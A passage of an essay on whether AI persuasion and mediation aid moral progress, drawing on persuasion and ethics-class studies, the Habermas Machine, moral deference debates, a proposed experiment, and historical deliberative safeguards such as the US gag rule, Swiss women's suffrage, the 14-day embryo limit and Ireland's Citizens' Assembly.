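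Defenders of safeguards might conclude that they can worry less about hidden slants in everyday chatbots, at least on topics that seldom come up. But members of a citizens' assembly have agreed to spend days on one subject, so an AI that argues with them has the sort of opportunity that produced the 21 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed-down AI suggests limiting how much an AI may write, and how fast. This removes much of its advantage over human speakers without excluding any argument.

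This evidence doesn't show whether AI helps or harms moral progress. In the basic-income experiment, the open conversation turned supporters against the policy and opponents towards it, and it moved the supporters further. Whatever the right view is, at least one group moved away from it or overshot. Critics of the safeguards therefore can't cite AI's persuasiveness as evidence that it would spread better views. But a good argument that people have never heard ought to change some minds, so defenders can't treat every large shift as manipulation.

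### Finding words a group can accept

AI can also influence people's views by helping them talk to each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this, which used a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one it predicted would win the most support. The members criticised this statement, and the system revised it.

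More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Participants' views also tended to converge, and the successful statements included minority objections while respecting the majority's position.

These are good results for a mediator, but agreement is weak evidence of better reasoning. People split over fish farming might all agree that farms should treat fish well, even if some of them had never considered whether the farms should exist. The system also looked for wording that suited the group's members, so its search did not directly account for the interests of the fish.

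Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots do not qualify as partners in discussion in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on and revising norms of their own. Monti thinks they still reshape the language people use to work out what they need and want. An AI mediator could have the same influence through its choice of words, even if it never states an opinion.

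The obvious next trial would measure what members learned as well as whether they agreed. Afterwards, each member could write the best case she can for the side she rejects, and supporters of that side could grade it without knowing who wrote it.

### What people do afterwards

The best evidence that a moral argument can change behaviour comes from teaching without AI. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read a philosophical article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, with an optional video. The other did the same with an article on charity. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

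The share of the first group's larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 per cent before the class to 45 per cent afterwards, while the charity group's share stayed at 52 per cent. Schwitzgebel had expected no effect, since his earlier work suggested that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors.

All the instructors who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, and many of the students had watched at least part of the video, so the article's reasoning may not have caused the result. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), a follow-up by the same authors, used instructors with a range of diets and showed the video to only half of the classes. Meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of larger purchases, and the drop may have been larger among students who had seen the video, though only 113 students supplied receipts this time. The share of students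 who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, whether or not they had seen the video.

One reading and one discussion cut these students' meat purchases by roughly 13 to 18 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog is right that most people who hear the argument carry on eating meat, but a noticeable minority of meals changed. It is less clear how long the change lasts. In a similar study by Jalil and colleagues, meat purchases fell by about four percentage points after a lesson on climate and health, but had almost returned to their old level by the end of the year.

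The closest AI equivalent is a study of charitable giving. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and tested how well an AI and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children could persuade them to donate. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

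Research on AI and meat is still incomplete. *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) used language models to play both the persuader and the person being persuaded. The stubborn characters at first became less willing to eat less meat, then more willing after about three rounds. It would be easy to put a real AI tutor in some of the Californian classrooms and collect the receipts.

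### Taking an AI's word for it

Some of those students may have stopped buying burgers simply because a teacher they respected thought they should. The philosopher Alison Hills discusses a similar case in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

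Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which Hills describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and judge similar cases that nobody has explained to her. If Eleanor's friend never mentioned fish, Eleanor can't tell whether eating fish is wrong too. Hills also thinks people need understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others.

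In his reply, *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch describes a man who has learned that he tends to support his country's wars when they begin and regret it later. The man has a friend who has usually judged these wars correctly from the start. Another war is about to begin, and the two disagree. Enoch thinks the man should defer to his friend. If he insists on trusting his own judgement, he exposes other people to a higher risk of serious wrong for the satisfaction of thinking for himself. Enoch grants that something is missing when people defer, but considers it less important than the people who might die.

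The two positions are more compatible than they first appear, because someone who defers can lack what Hills says is missing and still be right to defer in some cases, for the reasons Enoch gives.

But Enoch's argument depends on the friend's record, and AI has no comparable record on moral questions. People can often agree about a war in hindsight, but they have no such hindsight about fish farming. Højmark and colleagues' results also give them reason to wonder whose approval a model's opinion reflects. So Enoch's argument implies that people should not yet defer to AI on contested moral questions in general. They might still take its warnings seriously when caution requires little sacrifice. Someone who gives up farmed fish on an AI's advice loses little if the AI is wrong, but someone who accepts its assurance that fish feel nothing may be doing great harm.

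If a country gives up fish farming because it trusts an AI's advice, whether it has made moral progress depends on how moral progress is defined. *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress* says that a racist person who suddenly stops being racist has progressed morally if not being racist is better. Jamieson's minimal definition would also count the country's change as progress, provided the AI was right, but Jaeggi's would not.

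It seems best to call the change progress and then ask how secure it is. If the next version of the AI gave the opposite answer, a country that had only deferred to the AI would have no reason to keep its ban. It also would not know what to do about shrimp. If everyone relied on the same few models, people's agreement could feed back into the models and look like confirmation.

Not everyone has to understand the reasons, however. Most people who think slavery is wrong learned it as children, and many would struggle to answer a clever defender of it. The belief is secure because plenty of other people could answer him. A country could adopt an AI's conclusion in a similar way if enough of its teachers, lawyers, campaigners and farmers could explain the reasons without the AI's help. As a test, before an assembly votes on a recommendation that began with an AI, some of its members should have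 to defend it, unaided, against people who disagree.

### An experiment that could tell the difference

None of these studies separates better reasoning from mere persuasion, but a fairly simple experiment could. Researchers would recruit 2,000 people and have half discuss moral questions with an AI over several sessions. The other half would talk to the same AI about something else, such as holidays. A week later, with no AI to consult, everyone would read one new argument about a moral question that the sessions hadn't covered. Half of each group would get a sound version of the argument, and the rest would get a version with a planted flaw, such as a false statistic or a word that changes its meaning halfway through.

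The researchers would then measure how far people's views moved towards the argument's conclusion. Good reasoners should move further for a sound argument than for a flawed one. Let s be the average movement after a sound argument and f the average movement after a flawed one. The difference, s − f, measures how selective people are. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Group | s | f | s − f |
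|---|---|---|---|
| Talked about holidays | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Discussed ethics and became easier to persuade | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Discussed ethics and became harder to persuade | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Discussed ethics and reasoned better | 9 | 2 | 7 |

An ordinary persuasion study measures something like s alone, so it would have trouble distinguishing people who reasoned better from people who had only become easier to persuade.

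The flaws have to be factual or logical, so that people can identify them without knowing the moral truth. Half of the arguments should defend current practice and half should attack it. Otherwise, the researchers might think participants had good judgement when they had only come to prefer radical conclusions. The sound and flawed versions should also contain the same number of claims, because the number of claims alone seems to persuade people. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell participants about the flaws.

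If changes in people's opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, 500 people in each of the four conditions would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point gain in selectivity. The persuasion experiments were larger than that. Adding a third group, with human tutors in place of the AI, would require 1,000 more people and show whether AI offers anything that an ordinary seminar doesn't.

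Researchers could test the other claims with the same participants. Asking participants to explain an argument in their own words and apply it to a new case would measure understanding in Hills's sense. If they were students who agreed to share their campus receipts, researchers could also see whether they ate differently. Repeating the tests ten months later would show which changes had lasted.

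The results would help determine whether assemblies should ban members from using AI while they prepare. If the sessions made people more selective, a ban would deprive members of something valuable. If the sessions only made people easier to persuade, a ban would be justified even if the AI's own conclusions were usually right, because the next speaker to persuade them might be wrong. A single assembly has too few members to settle the question, but organisers could run the same test in dozens of assemblies and pool the results.

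## How past safeguards affected moral reform

Trials like that would take years, but there is already some historical evidence. Critics expect rules that protect deliberation to end up protecting prejudice, and legislatures and communities have long made such rules. We can test this claim against four cases: a ban on antislavery petitions in the US House of Representatives, a Swiss canton's right to decide who could vote on cantonal matters, Britain's time limit on embryo research, and the citizens' assembly that preceded Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion.

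### The gag rule

In the early 1830s, Americans could expect Congress to hear their petitions about slavery. House rules reserved the first thirty days of each session for petitions, according to the encyclopedia article *Gag rule (United States)*, and the House had each one read aloud, printed and assigned to a committee. The American Anti-Slavery Society began a petition drive in 1834. MattL's *The Gag Rule*, which reproduces a National Archives text, says abolitionists sent more than 130,000 petitions in 1837–38.

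On 26 May 1836 the House adopted three resolutions by Henry Pinckney of South Carolina. One denied that Congress had any authority over slavery in the states, and another said that Congress ought not to interfere with slavery in the District of Columbia. The third, the gag rule, set aside every petition about slavery. DocsTeach's *Gag Rule*, a page from the National Archives' teaching site, explains that the House stopped reading these petitions on the floor, printing them and sending them to committee, and that the rule took effect without anyone proposing a motion.

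The stated reasons for the gag rule concerned good order. Its supporters argued that Congress had no right to interfere with slavery, as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes, and that debating it could therefore achieve nothing. *Gag Resolution*, another encyclopedia article, quotes the complaint that the petitions caused "much irritation and ill feeling" between different parts of the Union.

The 1837 version of the House gag rule, transcribed in DocsTeach's *The "Gag Rule" Resolution*, covered all papers "touching the abolition of slavery". Petitions against abolition would also have gone unread, but the rule mostly affected abolitionists, because slavery was already legal and its supporters had little to petition for. In 1840 the House adopted a stricter, openly one-sided rule, which refused to receive petitions for abolition at all.

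The rule silenced petitioners in the North, including many women, who could not vote and had few other ways to address Congress. The House went further with enslaved people, resolving in February 1837 that they had no right to petition on any subject.

Defenders of a well-designed slowdown recommend an expiry date and a public vote on each renewal. The gag rule began with both. The 1836 resolution applied only to that session, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and the House renewed it every session until 1840, when it became a standing rule. The expiry date left the House without the rule for more than a month at the start of the next session, until it was renewed in January 1837, and each renewal vote obliged members to defend the rule again. The majority shrank from 117 against 68 in 1836 to 114 against 108 for the standing rule. But the standing rule needed no further renewals,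 so opponents now had to assemble a majority to repeal it.

That took them until 1844. Their leader was John Quincy Adams, a former president who now represented Massachusetts. Only a small group supported him at first, and he tried one parliamentary tactic after another to read petitions aloud, as DocsTeach describes. He won by arguing that the rule violated the constitutional right to petition, which allowed even congressmen who didn't want to abolish slavery to vote against the rule.

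The gag rule may even have helped the abolitionists. Lehman and Phelps conclude in the legal reference entry *Gag Rule* that public outcry over the rule aided the antislavery cause. It is also unclear whether the rule delayed abolition, since slavery outlasted it by 21 years and Congress would probably have rejected the petitions even if it had read them.

The outcry over the gag rule was possible because the House had blocked only petitions. Northern abolitionists could still publish newspapers and hold public meetings, and John Quincy Adams still spoke for them in Congress. In much of the South, postmasters withheld abolitionist mail, state laws punished people for circulating it, and organised white opposition to slavery had almost disappeared. This more thorough suppression largely worked, whereas the House's rule backfired. Critics of safeguards are therefore right to worry about rules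 that exclude arguments because of their subject, but the damage depends on how many other outlets remain for those arguments.

### Appenzell Innerrhoden

In Switzerland, women had no vote on whether they should be allowed to vote. Swiss cantons control many of their own affairs, and for most of the country's history they also decided who could vote on them. This autonomy was meant to let small communities govern themselves, but in Appenzell Innerrhoden, the smallest canton by population, it also let men exclude women from the Landsgemeinde, the open-air assembly where citizens vote on the canton's laws by raising their hands.

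Women in Zurich demanded the vote as early as 1868, according to Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons*. Swiss men granted it at the federal level in 1971, although only 28.7 per cent of men in Appenzell Innerrhoden were in favour, as Le News' *Swiss fact some Swiss women had to wait until 1991 to vote* (2017) reports. The 1971 change left cantonal voting to the cantons, so women in Innerrhoden could help elect the national parliament but had no say over a cantonal tax. The canton's men refused women the cantonal vote in 1973, 1982 and April 1990, according to Swissinfo's *Appenzell Inner Rhoden women celebrate 25 years of the vote*.

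Theresia Rohner, who lived in the canton, had by then complained to the Federal Court. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German political foundation, recounts that the court first referred the matter back to the next Landsgemeinde so the men could make the change themselves. The men dismissed it in 28 seconds, to cheers. About a hundred men and women then turned to the court, and Rohner received anonymous telephone threats.

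On 27 November 1990 the court ruled for the women. It held that a 1981 amendment to the federal constitution declaring men and women equal before the law took precedence over cantonal legislation, TIME's *Into the 20th Century* reported at the time. The ruling gave the cantonal vote to about 4,500 women, who joined the Landsgemeinde the following April.

Outside review therefore corrected the injustice, but slowly. The court's patience with the Landsgemeinde added perhaps a year to the 18 years that had passed since the federal change. Waiting had some merit, because men who had changed their own minds might have accepted the result more willingly. But the assembly spent only 28 seconds on the question, too little time to deliberate, and all the harm from the delay fell on the women.

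The court also relied on the national equality amendment. Swiss voters had passed it ten years after women gained the federal vote, so the electorate that approved it included women. Without the amendment, the judges would have had much weaker grounds for overruling the canton.

Local autonomy also helped reform. In February 1959, Swiss men rejected a federal vote for women by about two to one. On the same day, the men of Vaud gave women the vote in their own canton, 12 years before the federal change. Women in Innerrhoden got the cantonal vote 19 years after that change. If Vaud had 100,000 adult women in 1959, probably an underestimate, they gained 1.2 million woman-years of cantonal voting that they would not have had under a uniform national rule. The corresponding loss in Innerrhoden was about 86,000 woman-years.

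That comparison uses only two cantons and assumes that national reform would have come in 1971 anyway. If Vaud's example helped persuade other cantons, the benefit of autonomy was greater. A country can keep most of that benefit and avoid most of the loss by letting communities experiment while an outside court enforces a few basic rights. Switzerland arrived at roughly this arrangement in 1990.

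### The 14-day limit

Britain's limit on embryo research restricts what scientists may do without restricting who may argue or vote. After the first birth through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, it was unclear what scientists should be allowed to do with embryos in a laboratory. In 1982 the government set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its terms of reference included deciding what "policies and safeguards should be applied" (Hansard, 1984).

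According to *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019), the inquiry's 16 members made their main decision on 9 November 1983. They based the 14-day limit on the primitive streak, a thickening of cells that appears at about 15 days. Embryos rarely split into twins after that, so some people regard it as the start of a definite individual. The central nervous system begins to form about a week later. The report came out in 1984, and keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days has been a crime since Parliament put the limit into law in 1990.

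Warnock later explained that the law sets the limit in days because "everyone can count up to 14". If the limit were based on development, a researcher accused of breaking it could claim that the embryo was growing unusually slowly, and each case would need expert investigation. She conceded that the number might have been slightly different.

Before day 14, a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), decides whether to license each embryo research project. After day 14, no project is lawful, however valuable, and only Parliament can change the limit. In his introduction to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), the health lawyer Jonathan Montgomery points out that the limit also kept the parliamentary debate on very early embryos, because ministers could answer fears about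 experiments on more developed ones by saying that these weren't under consideration.

Politicians could also support the 14-day rule for different reasons. People who reject all embryo research and people who think embryos deserve no special respect could both treat it as a compromise. However, Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) repeats the observation that policymakers may have heard least from potential embryo donors.

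Participants in the Nuffield Council's 2016 workshop mostly agreed that the 14-day limit on embryo research had let science advance while keeping public confidence, though they disagreed about whether it had reconciled people's values or only arranged a "ceasefire". *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* (Appleby and Bredenoord, 2018) calls the limit a "shining example" of science policy. Critics in 1990 had predicted that scientists would respect a limit only until it became inconvenient. *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (Blackshaw and Rodger, 2021) argues that extending it now would confirm that prediction, especially as researchers have barely begun to study the second week of development.

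Others think the reasons for the limit no longer hold. Laboratories in Cambridge and New York reported in 2016 that they could grow embryos almost to the legal limit. Studying the two weeks after the limit might help explain miscarriages and conditions such as spina bifida, and scientists have few other ways to observe that period. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research, adds that the limit discourages even lawful projects that come close to it.

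The ethicist Anna Smajdor doubts both accounts. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she questions whether the rule was ever a moral constraint, since scientists in 1990 could not have broken it. She suspects it was a signal that some things were off limits. She is also sceptical of the case for extending it, because the public learns about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most.

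Her point about timing weakens the evidence for trust. The limit prevented almost nothing for 26 of its 36 years, so good compliance in those years is weak evidence of how well a limit works when people want to break it. Those years also provide little evidence of harm. A ban on superintelligence could be similar, because a limit on something nobody can yet do is relatively easy to accept, and people learn what they are giving up only when they reach it.

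The years since 2016 are therefore the main evidence on whether a provisional limit becomes permanent. The 1990 Act set no date for reconsidering the 14-day limit on embryo research. Parliament widened the permitted purposes of research in 2001 and revised the Act in 2008, but kept the limit both times. In a 2017 YouGov poll, 48 per cent of people favoured allowing research up to 28 days, 19 per cent supported the existing limit and 10 per cent wanted a total ban.

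Warnock herself then thought that even two or three extra days could teach scientists a surprising amount. She still wanted to keep the limit for the time being, though she said she was "not particularly proud" of her "timidity". She worried that reopening the question might revive political opposition to all embryo research and lose everything that supporters had gained since 1990.

A limit can last because people who would like to change it are afraid of what else might change. Warnock was not attached to the number 14, so her case differs from the endless pause Hanson fears, in which people grow attached to the restriction. If the 1990 Act had included a review date, reopening the question would have looked routine, though opponents might have been less reassured.

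Official bodies have since become more willing to recommend a longer limit. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending it to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026, after a review that included a public dialogue, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days. Under its proposal, the law would still contain a clear limit, and researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project. The limit is not permanent, but it is hard to change. Parliament has not yet amended the law, ten years after the limit began to constrain research.

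### Ireland's Citizens' Assembly

In 1983, Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, in an attempt to put a moral conclusion beyond ordinary politics. The amendment gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, so Parliament could not legalise most abortions without another referendum.

In 2016, Parliament set up the Citizens' Assembly to advise it on the amendment and several other subjects. It had 99 citizens and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. A polling company recruited the members to reflect the adult population by age, sex, social class and region. The assembly was meant to let ordinary people study a question that politicians had avoided, so politicians could not be members. People who campaigned on the issue and anyone not on the electoral register were also excluded.

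The excluded campaigners could still make their case. Over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaign groups on both sides, listened to women describe their experiences, and discussed the evidence at small tables. The public sent thousands of written submissions. Members then voted by secret ballot, and their recommendations went to a parliamentary committee, both houses of Parliament and finally the voters.

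| Stage | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum, 1983 | Add the Eighth Amendment | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Citizens' Assembly, April 2017 | Not keep the amendment in full | 79 | 12 |
| Citizens' Assembly, April 2017 | Replace or amend it instead of deleting it | 50 | 39 |
| Citizens' Assembly, April 2017 | Let Parliament make the law on abortion | 51 | 38 |
| Citizens' Assembly, April 2017 | Allow abortion without restriction as to reasons | 64% | 36% |
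| Parliamentary committee, December 2017 | Repeal the amendment outright | 14 | 6 |
| Lower house, March 2018 | Approve the referendum bill in principle | 110 | 32 |
| Upper house, March 2018 | Pass the referendum bill | 40 | 10 |
| Referendum, May 2018 | Replace the amendment | 66.4% | 33.6% |

Almost nine in ten assembly members wanted to change the amendment, but they were closely divided over how. The text that voters approved in 2018 allowed Parliament to regulate abortion by law, which was closer to the assembly's recommendation than to the outright repeal that the committee proposed. In January 2019, abortion on request became available up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, and the new law required a review within three years.

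People disagree about whether this was moral progress. Supporters think it ended a serious wrong to women, thousands of whom had travelled to Britain each year for abortions. Opponents think it removed protection from human beings who could not speak for themselves, and that those with the most at stake had no vote at any stage. A careful procedure doesn't resolve this disagreement, which is partly about who counts as a participant. The case shows only that protected deliberation can precede a large legal change, even when the constitution has entrenched the opposite position.

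The assembly may not have caused the change either. Public opinion was already shifting, particularly after the 2012 death of Savita Halappanavar, whom doctors had refused a termination during a miscarriage. Polls taken before the assembly met showed majorities for allowing abortion in more circumstances. The assembly probably influenced what politicians were willing to propose more than how people eventually voted.

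Irish voters have approved some proposals from deliberative bodies and rejected others. In 2015 they voted on two proposals from a convention of citizens and politicians. They approved same-sex marriage, with 62 per cent in favour, and rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, with 73 per cent against. In 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments on family and care based on a later assembly's recommendations, though the government had changed the wording.

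### Exclusion, review, expiry and power

The four questions for safeguards can apply to these cases, but they need to cover whom a rule excluded as well as what it kept them from saying.

| Case | Exclusion | Review | Expiry | Power to change the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gag rule, 1836–1844 | Antislavery petitions, and enslaved people entirely | By the House itself | Every session until 1840, then none | A House majority could repeal the rule, but petitions could not prompt a debate |
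| Appenzell Innerrhoden, until 1990 | Women | By a federal court | None | Only men could change the cantonal law, until the court intervened |
| 14-day limit, since 1990 | Research after day 14, but no arguments | By the regulator and ethics bodies, which can only advise | None | Parliament can change it at any time |
| Citizens' Assembly, 2016–2018 | Politicians and campaigners as members, though campaigners could speak | By a committee, Parliament and voters | A fixed task and a deadline | Advisory, followed by a binding referendum |

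The gag rule and Innerrhoden's voting rule both excluded people with strong reasons to object, and left the decision to people who benefited from their exclusion or were at least comfortable with it. The 14-day limit and the Irish assembly left far more room for objections. The Irish assembly let campaigners address it, though they couldn't vote, while the House refused to hear petitioners at all. On this evidence, restricting who decides is much less dangerous if the people excluded can still speak to those who decide.

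Expiry dates made less difference than one might expect. The US House kept renewing its gag rule on antislavery petitions, whereas the 14-day limit on embryo research has no expiry date and now faces a serious proposal for change. An expiry date forces a decision but leaves it with whoever holds the vote. If Innerrhoden's exclusion of women from voting had expired every year, the men would have kept renewing it.

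Outside review was more useful. A court had to overrule the Landsgemeinde in Innerrhoden because the assembly would not correct itself. The House eventually repealed its own rule, but its members answered to voters who could read about the dispute. Review bodies can also be slow or timid, as the Swiss court was at first, and they need the authority to act. The HFEA and the Nuffield Council, for example, can only recommend a longer limit.

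The food assembly bans arguments because they come from AI, whatever their subject, so the closest precedent is the House's 1837 resolution that enslaved people could not petition. That resolution wronged the people it silenced, while the assembly's ban may not wrong the AIs. But both rules deprive listeners of arguments they could learn from, a harm Mill warned of when opinions are silenced.

### What four cases can establish

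A different choice of cases could have led to different conclusions. Replacing the abortion referendum with the 2024 votes would make citizens' assemblies look less effective, and leaving out Vaud would make local autonomy look worse. A better study would choose a type of rule first and then collect every example of it. Women's suffrage in the Swiss cantons would be a good place to start, since researchers could compare all the cantons by date, voting procedure and whether neighbouring cantons had already changed.

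Hindsight also affects how we judge these safeguards. Almost everyone now condemns slavery and accepts that women should vote, so the gag rule and Innerrhoden's voting rule seem to have protected prejudice. People still disagree about embryos and abortion, and the rules in those cases seem like reasonable ways to handle disagreement. Many congressmen in 1836 also saw the gag rule as a compromise that would keep the peace. A reader a century from now might find the 14-day limit as hard to excuse as the gag rule, either because it delayed help for patients or because it allowed embryo research at all.

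All the participants in these cases were human. The abolitionists whom the House ignored could publish newspapers and hold meetings, and the women of Innerrhoden could go to court. An AI system has no such recourse, so an argument that only an AI has made could disappear if an assembly excluded that system. The antislavery petitions carried weight because so many people had signed them, but an AI system could draft 130,000 petitions in a day, and that number wouldn't show public support. Somebody would have to choose which ones to hear, and the gag rule shows the danger of leaving that choice to the majority whose conduct the petitions criticise.
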